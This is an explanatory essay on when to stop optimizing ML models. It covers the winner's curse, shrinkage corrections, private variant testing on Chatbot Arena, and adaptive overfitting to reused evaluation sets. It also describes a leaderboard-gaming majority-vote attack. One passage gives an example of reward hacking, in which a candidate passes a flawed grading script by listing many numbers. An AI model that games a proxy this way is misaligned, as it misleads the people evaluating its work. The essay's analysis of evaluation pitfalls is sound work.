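# Stopping optimization when the evidence is sufficient rather than when the score peaks

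## Two rules for deciding when to stop optimizing

In machine learning, optimization usually means producing a series of versions of something, scoring each one on a test, and using the scores to decide what to do next. The versions may be copies of a neural network saved at different points in its training, different wordings of a prompt, or successive drafts of a program that an AI agent keeps rewriting. Few of these processes have a natural end, so someone has to choose when to stop and which version to keep. There are two broad rules for making that choice. One is to keep the version with the highest score. The other is to decide beforehand what evidence would be good enough, and to stop once that evidence has been obtained.

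A system's *true performance* is how well it does on the goal people care about, over all the cases it will encounter. Nobody can observe this directly, so developers optimize a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for it. Each version being compared is a *candidate*, and the *selection set* is the group of test items whose scores decide which candidate is kept. A *held-out set* is a separate group of items not used in training or selection, so it can still give an unbiased measurement at the end.

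Suppose a training run saves 20 checkpoints (copies of the model's weights at successive moments), each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer scores each one on 100 items. Suppose also that chance errors in the scores are independent across checkpoints, which is a simplification, since checkpoints from a single run tend to fail the same items. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a score of 66% or 75% is unremarkable, and the highest of the twenty will typically be near 78%. Because all the checkpoints are equally accurate, any improvement found using a rule is a false positive, which makes this run a useful test of rules.

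### The rules stated

Candidate t is the t-th candidate the run produces, for t = 1, 2, …, N, and S(t) is its observed score on the selection set.

*Peak stopping* runs the optimization on to N and returns the candidate with the highest observed score:

k = argmax S(t), over t = 1, …, N.

An *evidence threshold* starts from a choice that the developer makes before seeing any results: a measure of evidence E(t), computed from everything observed up to candidate t, and a bar c. Optimization ends at

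τ = min { t : E(t) ≥ c },

and the rule returns candidate τ.

Probability theorists call τ a *stopping time* because the results up to any moment determine whether τ has arrived. The position of a peak is not a stopping time, since it depends on later results. A gambler at a roulette table can decide to leave once she has doubled her money, but she can't decide to leave when she is further ahead than she will ever be again, because that depends on spins still to come. Similarly, a developer who sees a score of 78 at checkpoint 9 can tell that it was the peak only after scoring checkpoints 10 to 20. Peak stopping therefore continues past the candidate it selects, unless the last one is the best, and it needs another rule, such as a budget, to determine when to stop looking.

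Lutz Prechelt's *Early Stopping* shows how awkward it is to search for the peak on a real curve. Prechelt tracked the error of a small neural network on a validation set (the usual name here for a selection set). The curve had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Four of these minima were the lowest point so far, and the lowest of all came at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400, instead of stopping shortly after the first deep dip at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%. Prechelt then compared 14 stopping criteria over 1,296 training runs on twelve problems. Even with the fastest criteria, about a fifth of the training time came after the checkpoint that was eventually returned, and with the slower ones, training took about twice as long as necessary.

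### "Early stopping" is usually peak stopping

In machine learning, "early stopping" usually means keeping the model with the best validation score, although the name suggests a threshold rule. Prechelt's criteria differ in when training stops. Some stop it once the validation error has climbed a set percentage above its lowest value so far, and others once the error has risen over several successive stretches of training. With each criterion, the result is the set of weights with the lowest validation error seen up to then. The documentation of a software library, Deeplearning4j's *Early Stopping*, likewise describes returning the saved model with the best validation score.

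So the point at which training ends is a stopping time, but the checkpoint kept is the best of all those scored. This is peak stopping with a way of setting N that takes less computation, and it has the same statistical problem. Prechelt reasons that with representative data the validation error is an unbiased estimate of real performance, and so expects the 1.1% gain to carry over to new cases. That reasoning is sound for a checkpoint chosen beforehand, but too optimistic for one chosen because its validation error was the lowest.

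### What a threshold can be set on

"Good enough" can refer to the observed score, the evidence about true performance, or the amount of optimization. People often switch between these meanings without noticing, but the differences matter.

One rule sets a threshold on the observed score, such as stopping at the first checkpoint that scores 75% or more. The developer can fix the threshold in advance, and the rule gives a proper stopping time, but it treats the observed score as the true accuracy. A checkpoint with a true accuracy of 70% scores at least 75% on 100 items about 16% of the time. Over twenty such checkpoints, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is about 97%, so the developer will almost always stop and report a 75% model when the run contains none. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a statistical analysis of systems that repeatedly revise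 themselves, similarly finds that accepting a change only when it measures as an improvement adds to the upward bias if most proposed changes are harmful.

An evidence threshold in the strict sense is more demanding, because it applies to the evidence that true performance has reached a given level. The developer still wants 75%, but now stops only at a score that a model no better than 75% would seldom get. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% scores 83 or more out of 100 slightly less than 4% of the time, so 83 could be the bar for a single check. The whole run of twenty 70% checkpoints has only about a 4% chance of producing such a score. If the checkpoints had been just under 75%, the chance that at least one of the twenty would reach 83 would have been too high, and the bar would have to rise. The required score also depends on the number of test items. With 1,000 items per checkpoint,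 a score of 77.5% would be as convincing as 83% is with 100.

A developer who sets a threshold on the amount of optimization stops after a set number of training steps or sampled answers, or once the model has moved a set distance from where it started, regardless of the results. Reaching the limit doesn't show that the results are good. The limit is meant to restrain the search when the proxy may be unreliable, because a harder search finds more of the proxy's faults.

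The word "sufficient" covers different things accordingly:

| Method | Threshold set on | What "sufficient" means |
|---|---|---|
| Target score, or satisficing in its simplest form | Observed score | The measured number has reached the target |
| Sequential tests, including tests that stay valid however often one looks | Evidence | Data this good would be rare if true performance fell short of the level |
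| Ending training or a hyperparameter search when gains fall within measurement error | Evidence | Any gain still available is too small to tell from noise |
| Acceptance tests in systems that modify themselves | Evidence | The new version really is better than the current one |
| Limits on search or on drift from a starting model | Amount of optimization | The search has gone as far as the proxy deserves trust |
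| Safety claims | Evidence | The failure rate lies below a stated limit, at a stated confidence |

The row on measurement error fits least well. The evidence in that row is about how much further optimization could still add, and a run can meet the condition even when its best candidate is poor.

### Wald and Simon

The statistical half of the idea comes from the Second World War. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), Navy Captain Garret Schuyler wanted a rule, specified in advance, for ending a gunnery experiment early. His question went to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020), which draws on a memoir by the group's director, W. Allen Wallis, calls the officer a general. In that account, tests of new ordnance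 took thousands of rounds, and the general remarked that a "wise and experienced" observer could sometimes tell within a few hundred that a design was much better or much worse than hoped.

Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman saw that a test might do better if its length depended on the data. They doubted they could work out the mathematics fast enough, so they took the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wald suspected that such tests might exist but would be weaker than existing ones. A day later he phoned to say that they were stronger and that he knew how to make them. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a plan for collecting cases "until the total evidence is strong enough to decide", in which the investigator chooses the risk of each kind of wrong decision.

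Wald's test (a running comparison of two hypotheses) addresses a narrower problem than the one a developer faces. The ordnance did not change during testing, but a model changes during training, so evidence about checkpoint 6 does not automatically apply to checkpoint 7. The developer has to decide both how many items to test each candidate on and how many candidates to make.

The other half came ten years later from the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon imagines someone selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. The seller sets an acceptance price and takes the first offer above it. Simon calls the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. He thinks chess players do something similar when they look for a "good" move rather than the "best" one. In two middle-game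 positions he tried, this kind of search cut the lines of play to consider from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100. He later named the strategy *satisficing*, from "satisfy" and "suffice".

Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices are very satisfactory. He answers that the two offers may never be available at the same time, and that the extra money may matter little to a seller who already has enough. He also shows that a threshold can itself be optimal. A seller who knew the distribution of future offers could compute the best acceptance price for today, which equals what he would expect to get by refusing today and continuing to choose well. Real sellers do not know the distribution, so they start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

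An evidence threshold cannot adjust the way Simon's aspiration level does. In his model the level falls when satisfactory options prove hard to find, which helps to ensure that the search eventually succeeds. This works for a house seller, who reads each price without error, but not for a developer reading noisy scores. If the developer keeps lowering the threshold until some candidate clears it, clearing it is no longer evidence that the candidate is good enough. Simon contributes the idea of a level that is good enough, and Wald adds the requirement to know how sure one is of having reached it, with the investigator choosing the acceptable risk of error.

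A practical drawback of a fixed threshold is that no candidate might ever meet it. Simon notes that his procedure does not guarantee a solution. Prechelt limited every run to 3,000 epochs for the same reason, and 1.5% of his records reached that limit. For sequential reliability tests, a US military handbook cited by Wojton and colleagues advises testers to plan for the longest test they can allow, not for the point at which they expect a decision. An evidence threshold therefore needs a budget and a default for when the budget runs out. The most natural default is to keep the version already in use.

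The idea has several names because it developed in separate fields. Statisticians speak of sequential analysis and stopping rules. For clinical trials, the US Food and Drug Administration uses "adaptive design", a broader term that covers any planned change to a trial in response to accumulating data. Operations researchers distinguish finding a feasible plan, one that meets every stated requirement, from finding the optimal one, and Simon relies on that distinction. In applied mathematics, Barshad and Censor (2025), in *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions*, work on "superiorization", which looks for a feasible point with a reduced, but not necessarily minimal, value of the objective, and they credit Simon for the reasoning. Superiorization is not mainly concerned with noisy measurements, so it shares Simon's half of the idea but not Wald's.

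### Two failures and a price

Peak stopping can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. One is fitting to noise, as with the 20 checkpoints. The top checkpoint ranks first by luck, so its score overstates its ability, an upward bias statisticians call the *winner's curse*. A held-out set reveals this bias because the checkpoint will tend to score about 70 on new items.

The other failure is exploiting flaws in the score. Suppose a script marks an answer correct whenever the right number appears anywhere in it. A candidate that lists fifty numbers per question will score very well, and it will score just as well on a held-out set marked by the same script. The high score isn't due to sampling error, so testing on more items won't lower it. Raising a proxy this way instead of doing the intended task is usually called *reward hacking*. A test of whether the evidence is sufficient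 offers little protection if its data come from the flawed script, because it will correctly show that the candidate does well on the proxy. Limits on the amount of optimization are mainly meant for this case.

A developer who stops at a threshold can miss later improvement. In the running example nothing is lost, since all the checkpoints are equally good. Suppose instead that checkpoint 6 has a true accuracy of 85% and checkpoint 15 has one of 95%. A developer who stops at checkpoint 6, with sound evidence that its true accuracy is above 75%, never reaches checkpoint 15. In Prechelt's experiments, the slower stopping criteria gave about 4% better generalization on average and took about four times as long. He advised using the fast ones unless a gain of that size was worth the extra training.

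## Why the highest observed score overstates true performance

The winner's curse comes from the error in each measured score, which varies with the test items sampled. This error averages zero for a candidate chosen in advance, but it is positive on average for the top scorer, because a large positive error helps a candidate come first.

### The size of the excess

Write the score of candidate k as

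S_k = μ_k + ε_k,

where μ_k is its true performance and ε_k is an error with mean zero and standard deviation e. If all K candidates have the same true performance μ, the highest score is μ plus the largest of the K errors. With independent and roughly normal errors,

E[max S_k] = μ + e × m_K,

where m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. One draw falls below z with probability Φ(z), so all K do with probability Φ(z)^K, and m_K is the mean of the distribution with that formula. It equals 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

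In the running example, e is 4.6 points and K is 20, so the expected excess is 4.6 × 1.87, or about 8.6 points. The expected highest observed score is therefore about 78.6%.

Comparing fewer checkpoints does little to reduce the excess, which falls from 8.6 points with twenty checkpoints to 7.1 with ten. With a hundred, it is 11.5. Adding test items works better, because the standard error e is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Scoring each of the twenty checkpoints on 400 items instead of 100 halves the excess to 4.3 points.

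These figures assume independent errors, but the errors of checkpoints scored on the same items are correlated. If the hundred items happen to be easy, every checkpoint scores too high. This shared luck doesn't affect which checkpoint comes first, so it adds nothing to the expected excess. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the expected excess becomes e × √(1 − ρ) × m_K, which is half the independent figure at ρ = 0.75. Neighbouring checkpoints often give nearly identical answers, so the bias in a real training run may be well below 8.6 points.

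### Real differences between candidates

Candidates usually do differ. Suppose their true performances vary around a mean m with standard deviation τ, again roughly normally. The observed scores then have variance τ² + e², because the real differences and the errors add up. To predict a candidate's true performance from its score, divide the covariance of the two by the variance of the score. The errors are unrelated to true performance, so the covariance is just τ², and

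E[μ_k | S_k] = m + B × (S_k − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + e²).

The *shrinkage factor* B is the variance in true performance divided by the total variance in scores. It is the fraction of a candidate's lead over the average that the developer should expect to be real. When all the candidates are equally good, B is zero and the best estimate for the winner is the group average. B approaches one when real differences are much larger than the noise, and the winner's score then needs little adjustment.

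If τ is 4.6 points, the same as e, then B is one half, and the best-scoring of twenty checkpoints will on average score about 82% and have a true accuracy of about 76%. That true accuracy is about 6 points higher than a typical checkpoint's, and the score overstates it by about another 6.

The developer can estimate τ roughly from the scores. If twenty scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, their variance is about 30, of which noise accounts for 21. That leaves 9 for real differences and puts B at about 0.3. A top score of 80% in a run averaging 71% then suggests a true accuracy near 74%. If the checkpoints share test items, the developer should subtract only the part of the noise that differs between checkpoints. Twenty scores give an imprecise estimate of τ, so the corrected figure is also uncertain. Corrections of this kind are in industrial use or close to it. *Breaking the Winner's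 Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) describes a fast version for production systems and reports that it had less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods, in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

### The top scorer is often still the right choice

Decision analysts call the same bias the *optimizer's curse*, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper describes an analyst who estimates the value of several projects, recommends the one with the highest estimate, and is then disappointed by how it turns out. In its simplest illustration, three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The expected disappointment is 0.85, which is m_K for three candidates.

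Smith and Winkler also let the three alternatives differ in true value, but a simulation error made their original figures for this case wrong. They published new ones in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With the true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper, and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At two standard deviations the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Across a wide middle range, then, the analyst probably chooses correctly but can still expect a result below the estimate.

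Choosing the highest score is not a mistake under symmetric uncertainty, although people often take the curse to mean that it is. If the developer has no prior information that distinguishes the candidates and measures them all equally well, the same m and B apply to each. Shrinkage then pulls every score towards the same centre in the same proportion and leaves the order unchanged, so the top scorer still has the highest expected true performance. The developer's mistake is to treat the top observed score as that expected performance, which is lower.

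Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make this separation exact for randomized experiments such as A/B tests. They compare the winner's estimate with the winner's own true mean and with the true mean of the best option. The first gap minus the second is the *regret*, which is what the decision-maker loses by not deploying the best option. In the example with τ = 4.6, the winner scores 82.1%, its true accuracy averages 76.1%, and the true accuracy of the best of the twenty checkpoints averages 78.6%. The score is therefore 6.0 points above the winner's own true accuracy and 3.5 points above that of the best checkpoint, so the regret is 2.5 points.

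In the simulations of Berman and colleagues, picking the top scorer had low regret because it uses all the data to make the choice. No method was always best for estimating the winner's value. The raw score was good enough when the options differed a lot, but cross-fitting was best when they were similar. Cross-fitting chooses on one part of the data, estimates on another, and then swaps the parts. Correcting the bias usually makes the estimate noisier, so a firm may no longer be able to tell whether a challenger beats its current version.

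### When the choice is wrong as well

The reassuring result needs both halves of the symmetry, and developers can easily lose either.

When some scores are noisier than others, the highest-scoring candidate may not be the best choice. Suppose candidates' true accuracies average 70%, with a standard deviation τ of 3 points. Candidate A scores 78% on 100 items and candidate B scores 75% on 1,000. For A, the shrinkage factor is 9/(9 + 21), or 0.3, so its expected true accuracy is 72.4%. For B, the noise variance is only 2.1, so the factor is 0.81 and the expected true accuracy is about 74%. B is the better choice despite its lower score. A search that tests new candidates briefly and established ones thoroughly will keep making the mistake of choosing candidates like A, because the least-tested candidates tend to have the most extreme scores.

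The highest score can also belong to a modification that makes the system worse. Suppose a well-tested current version has a true accuracy of 75%, and a developer tries twenty modifications whose true accuracies average 70% with a τ of 2 points. This is realistic, because most changes to a tuned system make it worse. The best modification will score about 79% on 100 items and look like a clear improvement. But its shrinkage factor is 0.16 and its expected true accuracy is about 71.5%, so adopting it lowers expected accuracy by about 3.5 points. Comparing raw scores, as self-improving systems do repeatedly, ignores the good prior reason to rank the current version above the modifications.

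### Choosing a checkpoint in practice

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, September 2026) measured the size of this effect in ordinary training runs. It covers 75 finished runs of supervised fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on example answers. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and were trained mostly on small sets of mathematics problems, with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints per run. The median gap between the best and worst checkpoints in a run was 3.5 percentage points, which looks like plenty of room for selection to help.

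Their cleanest test of the winner's curse split the evaluation items in half at random 200 times. Each time, they chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 on the other half. The *overstatement*, which is the gain on the selection half minus the gain on the held-out half, was 1.29 points (the last digit reflects rounding), or nearly all of the apparent gain. This is far below the 8.6 points in the running example, as expected with several hundred items and checkpoints whose chance errors largely overlap.

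Chang and colleagues then tested how much more validation data would help. For 60 of the mathematics runs, they chose checkpoints using between 32 examples and the full pool of 305 to 313, and tested the choices on separate items. They compared three ways of choosing: the accuracy of the model's generated answers, each checkpoint's agreement with the most common answer across checkpoints (which needs no answer key), and the validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the reference answers.

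| Way of choosing | Gain from 32 examples to the full pool | Gain over the final checkpoint, full pool | 95% interval for the gain over the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Agreement between checkpoints | +0.29 | +0.15 | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Validation loss | +0.05 | −0.70 | −1.37 to −0.09 |

(All figures are in percentage points.)

More data improved the choice of checkpoint, but even with ten times as much, the selected checkpoint was not measurably better than the last one. A repeat on 12 new runs used commonsense questions and a protocol fixed before training. Selecting with 1,024 validation questions gave gains of 0.09 and 0.12 points over the final checkpoint, again too small to distinguish from zero. These results are inconclusive and do not prove that the selected and final checkpoints perform equally well. The pooled figures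 also hide variation, since choosing by accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 mathematics configurations and hurt in 10.

The validation loss row shows a problem with the traditional way of stopping early, which is to keep the weights with the lowest loss. In these runs, that scored 0.7 points lower than doing no selection at all, and more data barely helped. Sampling noise would have shrunk as the data grew, so a more likely explanation is that loss and answer accuracy are best at different points in training, and even a precise measurement of loss can select the wrong checkpoint. The runs were short and the training sets small, though, and the final checkpoint would be a much weaker default in a long run that overfits badly.

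### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by the votes of users, who send a prompt and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. A statistical model turns these votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased variants there and publish only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

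Their argument applies the derivation above to ratings instead of accuracies. The expected maximum of N noisy ratings exceeds the expected value of any one of them. They tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of one of their models without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good release candidates, received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

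Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. It also objected to a simulation in which the best rating rose steeply with the number of variants, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the variants themselves. Arena estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it fades as new users vote. It added that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

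The point about overlapping intervals is correct but doesn't refute the criticism, because ordinary noise inflates the result when a company keeps the highest of many ratings. The intervals for the identical copies were roughly ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. On average, the better of two such copies would score 6 points above its true rating, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score a little over 20 points above.

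Arena has a stronger case about the simulation. Singh and colleagues describe variants whose true skill varies, so the maximum rises partly because testing more variants finds better models. New votes after release also dilute the bias, and about half of the excess is gone once a model has as many new votes as it received during testing. But Arena used to announce a privately tested model after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the announced rating could rest largely on the votes used to select the model. Arena has since promised to mark such ratings "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in after release, if the company tested more than ten models in parallel. This is a sensible fix for the rating, but it does nothing about the missing scores of withdrawn models. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena, in its first reply, had skipped over the incentive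 to submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers.

### Separating selection from estimation

The standard remedy is to report the winner's score on a held-out set. With only 100 items in total, an even split leaves 50 for choosing the winner, which makes the choice less reliable, and 50 for reporting its score, which gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. The result also depends on which items land in each half.

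Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, reduce the dependence on one split by using many. Their method, SIREN, starts when a search over prompts or programs has finished and left a shortlist. It needs a pool of test items that the search never touched, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the shortlist, so that nothing learned from here on can add a candidate.
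2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Use the scoring half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half using those weights.
5. Repeat with new divisions (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.

SIREN computes its confidence interval by randomly reweighting the test items thousands of times. Each item can affect the result by shifting the weights and by counting towards a held-out score, and the interval accounts for both effects. An ordinary interval around the winner's score leaves out the effect on the weights.

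The guarantee holds for a fixed shortlist, independent test items, a large pool, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Taking the top scorer violates the last condition because a tiny change in the scores can switch the winner. When Zhang and colleagues took the top scorer in a simulation with near-ties, coverage (the share of intervals that contained the true value) dropped to 89.8%, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with smooth weights.

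Tests of SIREN covered the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets, making 176 combinations. The winner's raw score exceeded a common reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference. For law with random search, the raw score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 15 of 44 cases, and SIREN did so in 42.

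Those numbers overstate SIREN's advantage because the reference value is the performance of its own soft weighting. Each candidate's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate at 80% gets only about 5% more weight than one at 75%. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and most of the raw score's "bias" may be the difference between the best candidate and a typical one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes this difference with bias. When they judged each method against fresh-data performance under its own deployment rule, the average error was 0.22 points for the raw winner and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases. A developer who plans to deploy the single best prompt would learn more from its score on an untouched held-out set, provided that repeated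 use doesn't turn that set into another selection set.

### When a separate sample does not help

Splitting the data works because a new sample brings new errors. It fails if the error stays the same in every sample, which can happen when a fitted model supplies the scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this with a noise-free example.

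A treatment can have any strength t between 0 and 1. Its true benefit rises in a straight line to a maximum of y at strength t₀, then falls in a straight line to zero at full strength. An analyst with unlimited data from randomly assigned strengths fits a straight line through the origin. Because the fitted line always rises, the analyst recommends full strength and predicts a benefit of (1 + t₀)y/2, although the true benefit there is zero. With t₀ = 0.9, the predicted benefit is 95% of the best achievable. The line still fits the historical data closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.03y², because its large errors are confined to the narrow range above 0.9. Training a second model on a separate sample doesn't reveal the error, because it produces the same line. A similar result holds for models flexible enough to fit the truth, where the bias comes from regularization, the usual practice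 of pulling estimates towards zero to prevent overfitting.

To test whether this overstatement matters at a realistic scale, researchers simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a model to predict each refugee's chance of employment, still gave estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the real gains are zero, and one of the teams the researchers criticised has since produced estimates that don't use the model. But the method is common. Of 55 papers the researchers collected from the journal *Management Science*, 53 used a model's predictions to evaluate their recommendations, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the recommendations.

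The result doesn't apply when a developer grades twenty checkpoints on randomly drawn items using a correct answer key. Each checkpoint's average score is then an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, and fresh items remove the winner's curse, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge for any finite set of options measured directly. If the developer scores candidates with a learned model of quality, fresh items don't give this protection, because the same faulty model scores the candidates on those items too.

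## What happens when one evaluation set is consulted many times

The calculations for the winner's curse assumed that twenty checkpoints were each scored once and that no score affected any other checkpoint. In most optimization, earlier scores help determine later candidates. A developer who notices that short prompts score well writes more short prompts, and an agent that sees a change raise the score builds its next change on top of it. Information about the particular items in the selection set therefore gradually enters the system, causing an error called *adaptive overfitting*.

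### How scores leak information

The leak is easiest to see where there is nothing to learn. Take a competition whose hidden yes/no labels are coin flips, so that no method can beat 50% on new items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how to climb its leaderboard anyway:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses and note their scores.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

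A score of 51% doesn't show which of a list's answers are right, but over hundreds of such lists the right answer gets slightly more votes on most items. The accuracy of the majority vote exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of lists and n is the number of items. With 4,000 items and 1,000 lists, the majority vote scores about 61%, while keeping the best single list would give an apparent accuracy of about 52.6% through the winner's curse. When Blum and Hardt ran this attack with 4,000 leaderboard labels out of 12,000, the final submission did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

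Kaggle, which hosts many of these competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places. This doesn't prevent the attack, which works whenever the rounding is finer than about 1/√n, or 0.016 here. A developer with no bad intentions does a mild version of the same thing by combining twenty small changes because each scored slightly better on the same items.

### Why the usual error bound fails

For k candidates fixed before anyone sees a score, the error is easy to bound. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, misses its true value by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). Adding up this probability for all k candidates gives

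P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n ).

The number of candidates appears only inside a logarithm, so ε grows slowly as more are tested. With 4,000 items and 95% confidence, ε is 2.1 percentage points for one candidate, 3.6 for a thousand and 4.7 for a million.

The first step fails for adaptive candidates because Hoeffding's inequality requires a candidate that doesn't depend on the items. The error can then grow with √k instead of √(log k), as it does with the majority vote, where it reaches 11 points after a thousand submissions. Blum and Hardt also cite a hardness result showing that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can keep all its estimates accurate for many more than n² adaptively chosen candidates.

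Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show one way to repair the bound. If b bits are enough to write down everything the developer has learned from the selection set, there are at most 2^b possible records of that feedback. For a fixed way of working, each record leads to one next candidate, so at most 2^b candidates could have followed. That list exists before anyone looks at the data, and the old argument applies with 2^b in place of k:

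ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

An exact score on 4,000 items takes about 12 bits to record. A thousand such scores take 12,000 bits, which makes the bound more than 100 points and therefore uninformative. A thousand yes/no answers, at one bit each, would give a bound of 30 points, and fifty would give 7. The developer can therefore consult the set many times if each consultation reveals very little.

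### The reusable holdout

The same six researchers had opened the formal study of this problem a year earlier, in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). Their *reusable holdout* gives the developer free use of a training set but allows access to the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each candidate the developer asks about, the program does the following:

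1. If the budget B has run out, it gives no answer.
2. Otherwise it computes the candidate's score on the training set and on the held-out set.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold T, such as 0.01, it returns the training score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score plus a little random noise, and reduces B by one.

A developer whose training scores hold up on the held-out set learns nothing more than that, and only overfitting uses up the budget. The method also adds noise to the threshold so that no single held-out item can change the probability of any answer by much. This property, called *differential privacy*, limits how closely later candidates can fit those items.

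The guarantee covers m questions, chosen in any way. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that n is at least of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{ B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)) }.

Since m appears only in logarithms, the permitted number of questions grows exponentially with n, but the constants are large. For a thousand questions, answers within 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 70 million held-out items. Dwork and colleagues say that tighter settings are possible, and the method may work well with far less data. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for test sets of the usual size.

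### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt ask for less. They give up on an accurate score for every candidate and try only to report the best result so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses losses (error rates, for example), so lower is better. It starts with R₀ = ∞ and a step size η, and handles candidate t as follows:

- If the candidate's loss on the selection set is below R_{t−1} − η, publish that loss as R_t, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
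- Otherwise, publish the old figure again, so that R_t = R_{t−1}.

The Ladder sets a threshold on the margin of improvement, which limits what the developer can learn from small fluctuations. It doesn't determine when to stop, and clearing the threshold doesn't show that a candidate is good enough.

The guarantee holds however the candidates arise. With high probability, after each of k submissions, the published loss differs from the lowest true loss among the candidates so far by no more than

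O( (log(kn) / n)^{1/3} ).

The proof bounds the number of possible feedback records. A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by η at most about 1/η times, and the time and value of each fall are enough to reconstruct all the feedback. Recording them takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. A smaller η allows finer improvements to be reported but lengthens the record, and the cube root in the bound comes from balancing the two. With 4,000 items and 1,000 submissions, the bound is about 0.16, or 16 points, before constants, so the worst-case guarantee is much weaker than the 3.6 points for candidates fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k / n), even with fixed candidates.

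The practical version of the Ladder sets its margin from the data. A new candidate must beat the best one by more than one standard error of the difference between them on the same items. This is roughly a significance test at the 0.15 level, applied repeatedly without correction. Its designers call it a heuristic, but it withstood the majority-vote attack with only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. That competition had little overfitting, so the comparison shows that the Ladder did no harm there but can't show a benefit. Competitors can also weaken the protection by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), with M accounts the number of items needed to keep the error within ε grows as M/ε³, up to logarithmic factors.

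### The overfitting that mostly failed to appear

Two studies in 2019 found that heavily used benchmarks were mostly still informative, although on this theory they should have stopped being so years earlier. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures for building CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images, to make new test sets. Existing models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but the improvements from older to newer models largely carried over. Adaptive overfitting should have reduced those improvements, so the lower scores probably had another cause. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions with the final rankings on separate data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

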